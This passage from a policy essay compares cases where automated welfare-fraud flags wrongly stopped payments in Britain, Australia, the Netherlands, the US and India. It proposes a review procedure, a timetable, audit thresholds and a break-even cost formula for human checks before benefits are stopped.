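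| Prior notice | None | A conversation with the officer | None | A request for documents, usually with no reminder | A questionnaire in an online account that many people no longer used |
| Who decided | Temporary staff | An officer decided on the excuse, nobody on the cancellation | Unclear for cancellations | Officials | Nobody |
| Payment during the dispute | Stopped | Suspended | Stopped | New claims waited unpaid, existing ones continued until the decision | Stopped |
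| How the error came to light | Claimants' calls, MPs and the press | Lawyers advising on another matter | Families, a court petition and journalists | Parents' objections and official inquiries | Lawsuits, journalists and an audit |

Entitled families lost money under both Britain's simple match and the Dutch machine-learning model, so the kind of software explains little about why these losses happened. Dedyaev compared six American systems and argues that the most important factor is who bears the cost when the algorithm is wrong. He cites Los Angeles County's homelessness prevention system, which deliberately leaves that cost with the state. In the five cases in the table, households usually went without the money until they had proved their case, and several agencies counted a missing reply against them.

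The agencies' routine checks did not catch the errors. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* credits its own reporting and the Guardian's with exposing the faulty travel data. In Australia, the head of the main welfare lobby had wanted the penalty system scrapped since 2018, according to AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*. She objected to the system as brutal. She could not have foreseen a legal fault that began in 2022, but a department that took such warnings seriously might have examined its cancellations sooner.

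Officials took part in stopping payments in the British, Australian and Dutch cases, but each group faced a different problem. The British staff had no evidence to weigh against the travel record, and the Australian officers had no choice once they had rejected an excuse. The Dutch officials had both evidence and a choice, but they worked under a rule that was far too harsh.

All five cases are known because they went badly. Schemes that stop payments without much trouble may also skip notice or rely on a single database, so the comparison can't prove that these features caused the harm. But it can show where a different step would have protected a particular family, and the procedure below is based on those steps.

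### Checking the flag

The agency should first look for a second, independent source that could show the flag is wrong, since this step requires nothing from the household. Rereading the database behind the flag, as an investigator did in Walter Barry's case in Michigan, would only repeat any error in that database.

The agency should drop the cases it can clear using the second source and treat the rest as unresolved, because finding nothing in that source doesn't confirm the flag. Payroll records, for example, don't cover the self-employed.

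When a case starts from a risk score, an official first has to find a specific discrepancy, such as a wage the claimant did not declare. Without one, the agency has no grounds to stop payments, however high the score.

### What the household receives

The notice should include the evidence as well as the reason. A parent can answer "an airline list shows you flying from Belfast to Málaga on 3 March, and we have found no return flight", but can do very little with "our records suggest a change in your circumstances".

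A recipient challenging a termination probably doesn't need the system's source code. In Stewart's sample of legal disputes, people who had seen only a system's outputs, or could infer a pattern from them, won 56 of 58 resolved cases. Those cases reached a court or regulator and are not typical, but giving recipients a record they can dispute is a good start.

Gilman would keep the word "fraud" out of these cases until a human adjudicator has found that the claimant acted deliberately. A practical reason to agree is that someone frightened by the word may not open the next letter. The form should also be short. In its relaunch, HMRC sends the questionnaire of more than 70 questions only to people whose first answers suggest they may have rights under the Brexit withdrawal agreement.

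The agency should contact the claimant through several channels, such as a letter, a text message and the online account. Texts are risky because, as Gilman notes, criminals have built fake agency websites to collect personal details. A text without a link could tell the claimant to expect a letter and to call the number printed on an earlier one.

A month is a reasonable time to answer if it starts when the letter arrives. If it starts on the date printed on the letter and the post takes two weeks, the household has only half a month. Someone who asks for more time to get a document from a school or a doctor should get an extension.

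### Households that do not answer

Before stopping payments because a household has not responded, a caseworker should try to reach it directly, and the method of contact matters. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC invited claimants to telephone interviews early in its pilot, but few attended and HMRC dropped the step. In the relaunch, its staff called and texted people instead. An agency could call at different times of day and, where the law allows, ask a school or clinic whether it has a newer address for the household.

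The timetable below is one way to fit the steps together.

| Day | What the agency does | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software flags the claim | Continues |
| 1 to 5 | Staff check a second source | Continues |
| 7 | The agency sends the notice and evidence by letter, text and online account | Continues |
| 24 | It sends a reminder | Continues |
| 40 | The time to answer ends, and a caseworker starts calling anyone who has not replied | Continues |
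| 47 | The caseworker decides and records the reason | Continues |
| 61 | The decision takes effect unless the household has appealed | Stops if the decision was to stop it |

If a household still doesn't answer after the caseworker has tried every contact, and there is evidence that it no longer qualifies, a suspension is safer than a termination because the household can get its payments and arrears back with one call, without a new application. HMRC now expects a suspension to last up to about five weeks before any termination. Five weeks is short for someone in hospital, and an agency could leave a suspended claim open for several months at almost no cost.

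### The caseworker's decision

The caseworker needs the original record, the second source and the household's answer, and must be free to continue the payment. Managers can undermine this freedom without changing the rules. Gilman quotes a former caseworker who said that American staff could lose their jobs for approving too much but faced no consequences for denying people what they were due. An agency that measures its caseworkers by savings will create the same incentive, so it also has to count wrongful stops against them.

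The caseworker should record a reason for either decision, not only for disagreeing with the software, as in Telangana, and the reason must identify the evidence. Gilman cites a study of food-aid fraud hearings in Colorado in which judges accepted a signature on a complex 16-page application as proof that the claimant meant to deceive.

Recorded reasons are also the best response to Telangana's complaint, reported in an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, that in-person checks were open to corruption. A caseworker who wants a bribe can invent a reason, but this is harder if a colleague may visit the same household and check it.

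A cleared flag also has to stay cleared, which did not happen in Barry's case. Marks told Parliament that HMRC's plans for a longer travel search include steps to avoid investigating people again for the same risk. If the record was wrong, the agency should also tell the department that supplied it, or another programme may act on the same error.

### Paying during an appeal or a backlog

If the household appeals within the two weeks before the stop takes effect, payments should continue until someone who was not involved in the original decision has ruled on the appeal. This gives the agency a reason to hear appeals quickly, since it keeps paying benefits until the ruling.

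An unread document from the household should also block any stop to its payments. A simple software rule could enforce this, which would guard against the mistake that New Zealand made. However, an agency with too few staff might then keep paying thousands of ineligible people.

The agency can limit that cost by releasing flags only as fast as its caseworkers can review them. The Home Office sent HMRC 40,537 matches for the first rollout. Basic checks removed 2,077 of these, and HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries before it stopped and deferred the rest. The relaunch began with a weekly cap, but roughly 3,450 of its enquiries were still open by late July 2026. Many of those families will still have had time to reply, but nobody outside HMRC can tell how many had already replied and were waiting for HMRC to read their answers.

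### Audits and a limit on errors

The agency should regularly take a random sample of the payments it has stopped and have a separate team investigate each household afresh, including those that never complained. It should also check some of the claims it cleared to see how many came from ineligible households.

A legislature or minister should set a limit on wrongful stops before the scheme begins. The limit can't be set just by weighing savings against harm. HMRC's estimates imply that each correct stop saves about £6,300. If a wrongful stop does £500 of harm, the savings would outweigh the harm even with 12 wrongful stops for every correct one, which few people would accept as fair. The limit is a political choice, so it should not be left to the team that has to meet the savings target.

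Suppose the agency audits 100 stops a month and halts the scheme if more than 10 are wrongful. If the true error rate is 5%, the audit will halt the scheme about 1% of the time. At a true rate of 10%, it will do so about 42% of the time, and at 20%, more than 99%. A sample of 100 is therefore enough to catch a scheme with a very high error rate without often halting one with a low rate.

Mid-September was a natural point for HMRC to carry out such an audit. According to the National Audit Office's weekly figures, HMRC opened 962 enquiries in the first three weeks of the rollout, and those families' one-month deadline to reply had passed by mid-September. HMRC then increased new enquiries from 268 a week to 1,438. Roughly six in ten suspensions overall affected eligible families, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

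Calls from claimants were a weaker signal. They rose from 4% of active enquiries in mid-September to 13% two weeks later, but they had already reached 10% in August, when there were few cases. HMRC opened about 14,600 more enquiries after the week when calls reached 13%, and it suspended payments immediately in nearly all of them.

A change of procedure should also trigger a new audit. The board that approved HMRC's data sharing now requires agencies to declare changes in an annual check. The first rollout caused its damage within three months, so an annual check could easily come too late. The National Audit Office makes a more useful recommendation, that HMRC reassess the risks whenever it can't get the staff assumed in the plan.

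The agency also needs to be able to stop the software. Gilman recommends contracts that let the agency cancel a poorly performing system without penalty. An automatic halt is valuable because these systems are much easier to start than to undo. According to Dedyaev, Michigan started MiDAS with one administrative decision, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

### The break-even condition

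Reviewing flags costs money, and the earlier calculation for American food aid assumed that reviewers never clear an ineligible household. A fuller version allows for their mistakes in both directions. Per flag, a review before the stop is worth its cost if

(1 − p) × q × H > c + p × d × b × (1 − r) + p × e × L

where

- p is precision
- q is the chance that the review catches a wrong flag
- H is the average harm of a wrongful stop
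- c is the cost of the review
- d is the delay in months
- b is the monthly payment
- r is the share of the extra payments that the agency recovers
- e is the chance that the reviewer clears a correct flag by mistake
- L is the loss from each correct flag cleared by mistake

The left side is the harm that the review prevents. The right side is the sum of the reviewer's time, the extra payments to ineligible households, and the losses from ineligible households that the reviewer fails to catch.

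Suppose an agency reviews 100 flags, of which 41 are correct, the same share as in the British figures from March 2026. Each review costs £50 and delays the stop by one month. Reviewers catch 80% of the wrong flags but also clear 5% of the correct ones, at a loss of £1,000 each. The monthly payment is £113, slightly less than Child Benefit for one child, and the agency recovers none of the extra payments made during the delay. All these inputs are illustrative except the share of correct flags and the approximate size of the payment.

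| For 100 flags | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful stops prevented | 59 × 0.8 | 47.2 |
| Cost of reviews | 100 × £50 | £5,000 |
| Extra payments to ineligible households | 41 × £113 | £4,633 |
| Losses from correct flags cleared | 41 × 0.05 × £1,000 | £2,050 |
| Total cost | | £11,683 |
| Cost per wrongful stop prevented | £11,683 / 47.2 | about £250 |

The review is worthwhile if the average wrongful stop causes more than about £250 of harm. The next table changes one or more assumptions and keeps the others.

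| Change | Break-even harm |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch only 20% of wrong flags | £990 |
| The agency recovers half of the extra payments | £198 |
| The stop comes two months later, as in the timetable above | £346 |
| Each review costs £228 | £625 |
| Each correct flag cleared by mistake costs £6,300 | £478 |
| The last three changes together | £953 |
| Precision is 84% | £1,460 |
| Precision is 95% | £5,120 |

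The cost of protecting each household depends on how well reviewers catch wrong flags. A reviewer who catches one wrong flag in five costs as much as one who catches four in five, so protecting each household costs four times as much with the first reviewer.

The £228 figure comes from HMRC's plans. HMRC expected to spend £28 million over five years on the travel scheme and some smaller ones, and to find about 75,000 ineligible claims from the travel data. At the pilot's success rate of 61%, finding that many would take about 123,000 enquiries at £228 each. This overstates the cost of review, because the £28 million also covers the smaller schemes and work that HMRC would have to do even if it stopped payments first. The true break-even point for a scheme like this is probably between £250 and £950.

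The average suspension of Child Benefit may not do that much harm, since most families got their money back within months and some were well off. But for a family with no savings, the cost could quickly exceed £250. Food aid, a basic income payment or health cover would pass the test far more easily.

The condition also gives a pound lost by a poor family the same weight as a pound lost by the Treasury. If an extra pound matters twice as much to the family, the break-even figures halve. And people may have a legal right to respond before an agency decides against them, even when hearing them costs more than it saves.

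### Cost, fraud and debt

The most common objection to human review is its cost. Reviewing every case in Britain's first rollout at £50 each would have cost £1.2 million. Stopping payments to ineligible families a month later would have added about £1.5 million, and wrongly clearing 5% of those families would have added £2.9 million, assuming £6,300 per family. The total of £5.6 million is less than a tenth of the £60 million that HMRC expects to save. If reviewers had identified 80% of the eligible families, they would have protected about 11,500 of them at a cost of roughly £490 each.

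More than half of that cost comes from ineligible families whom reviewers clear by mistake. An agency worried about the expense should therefore train its reviewers and check their decisions before shortening the notice period.

A government that accepts no loss to fraud, as some people think it should, has to accept more wrongful stops, and the public pays for those too. Gilman quotes two scholars, Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who point out that shops and credit card companies accept some theft because preventing all of it would drive customers away. The comparison is limited because these businesses risk their own money, not the public's.

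A warning can also help a fraudster. Someone who has emigrated may collect another payment or use the month to invent a British address. When monthly payments are small, the extra loss is limited, and a second source may expose the false address. Identity theft is different, because an organised group using stolen identities would disappear after a warning and keep whatever it had received.

When an agency suspects a stolen identity, it can reasonably hold the money first, because the real owner of the identity also has an interest in stopping the thief. It should then contact the real owner the same day, using contact details it had before the suspicious claim, and let an official release the payment as soon as that person responds. This exception needs a strict limit, because an agency could otherwise label any mismatch possible identity theft and go back to stopping payments without warning.

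Continued payments can also become debts, and fear of this puts off some claimants with a good case. The agency could promise to recover the money only if the claimant lied or appealed with no honest basis. It would give up very little by doing so, because the starting example already assumes that it recovers nothing, and recovering half would lower the result only from £250 to £198.

### Better data and simpler rules

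A more serious objection is that money spent on reviewers would do more good elsewhere. Gilman argues that individual hearings don't fix structural faults in the software. She recommends simpler eligibility rules, testing before launch and published error rates. She also supports "rules as code", which means writing laws in a form that computers can run. She cites an audit of a state's screening tool for five benefit programmes, which found major coding errors that broke the law.

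She is right about many of the errors. Australian software, for example, counts four weeks from the wrong day. Testing the program on a few invented cases would have found the fault for everyone, and caseworkers should not have to catch it one job seeker at a time. Fewer requirements would also have given people fewer ways to fail, and studies Gilman cites found that simpler procedures did not increase fraud.

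The British figures give a rough idea of how much better data can help. The late payroll check cleared 38% of the eligible claimants without needing a reply, and the rest had to persuade HMRC themselves that they were eligible. HMRC has since looked at border entry data, self-assessment tax returns, benefit records and credit reference data. The National Audit Office reports that most of this work is exploratory and that none of these sources has yet reliably improved the test of residence.

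Nor can data settle a question of judgement, such as whether a penalty is appropriate in someone's circumstances.

Still, the break-even table supports part of the objection. When precision rises from 41% to 84%, the harm needed to justify a review rises almost sixfold. An agency should first fix its rules and data, then concentrate its reviewers on the flags that remain doubtful. High precision justifies lighter checks only if the agency has measured it on a random sample.

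### Exceptions and lighter checks

The agency can stop some payments without the full procedure. When a claimant asks to end a benefit, the agency should skip the month of letters and just confirm the request through a second channel, in case someone else, such as a controlling partner or a thief, made it.

A registered death also justifies a quick stop, but only if the agency has matched more than a name. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* shows what can happen otherwise. The agency should write to the address at once and restore the payment the same day if the person recorded as dead replies. A surviving partner or child may depend on the money, so the letter should explain how they can claim in their own right.

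For other flags, the amount of checking could depend on how reliable the evidence is and how much the household could lose. Stewart similarly suggests stronger rights of access to evidence where the stakes are higher. Nowak argues that technology can change quickly where a mistake leads to a wasted trip, but must change slowly where a person would lose their aid.

| Reason for the stop | Check before it takes effect |
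|---|---|
| The claimant asks to end the benefit | Confirmation through a second channel |
| A death record matches on a unique number | Immediate letter and same-day restoration if it is wrong |
| Another agency reports a benefit that it pays to the same person | Notice and time to answer, with a caseworker if the person disagrees |
| A suspected stolen identity | Immediate hold and contact with the real person the same day |
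| A travel, vehicle or tax record conflicts with the claim | Full procedure |
| A risk score with no specific discrepancy | No stop until an official finds evidence |

The size of the payment at stake is a poor guide to the harm a household could suffer. A reduction of £40 a month may be trivial for one family and leave another unable to pay for heating, and the agency usually can't tell from the flag which family it is dealing with. Any claimant who reports hardship or illness, or disputes a fact, should therefore be able to move their case from a lighter check to the full procedure with a telephone call.
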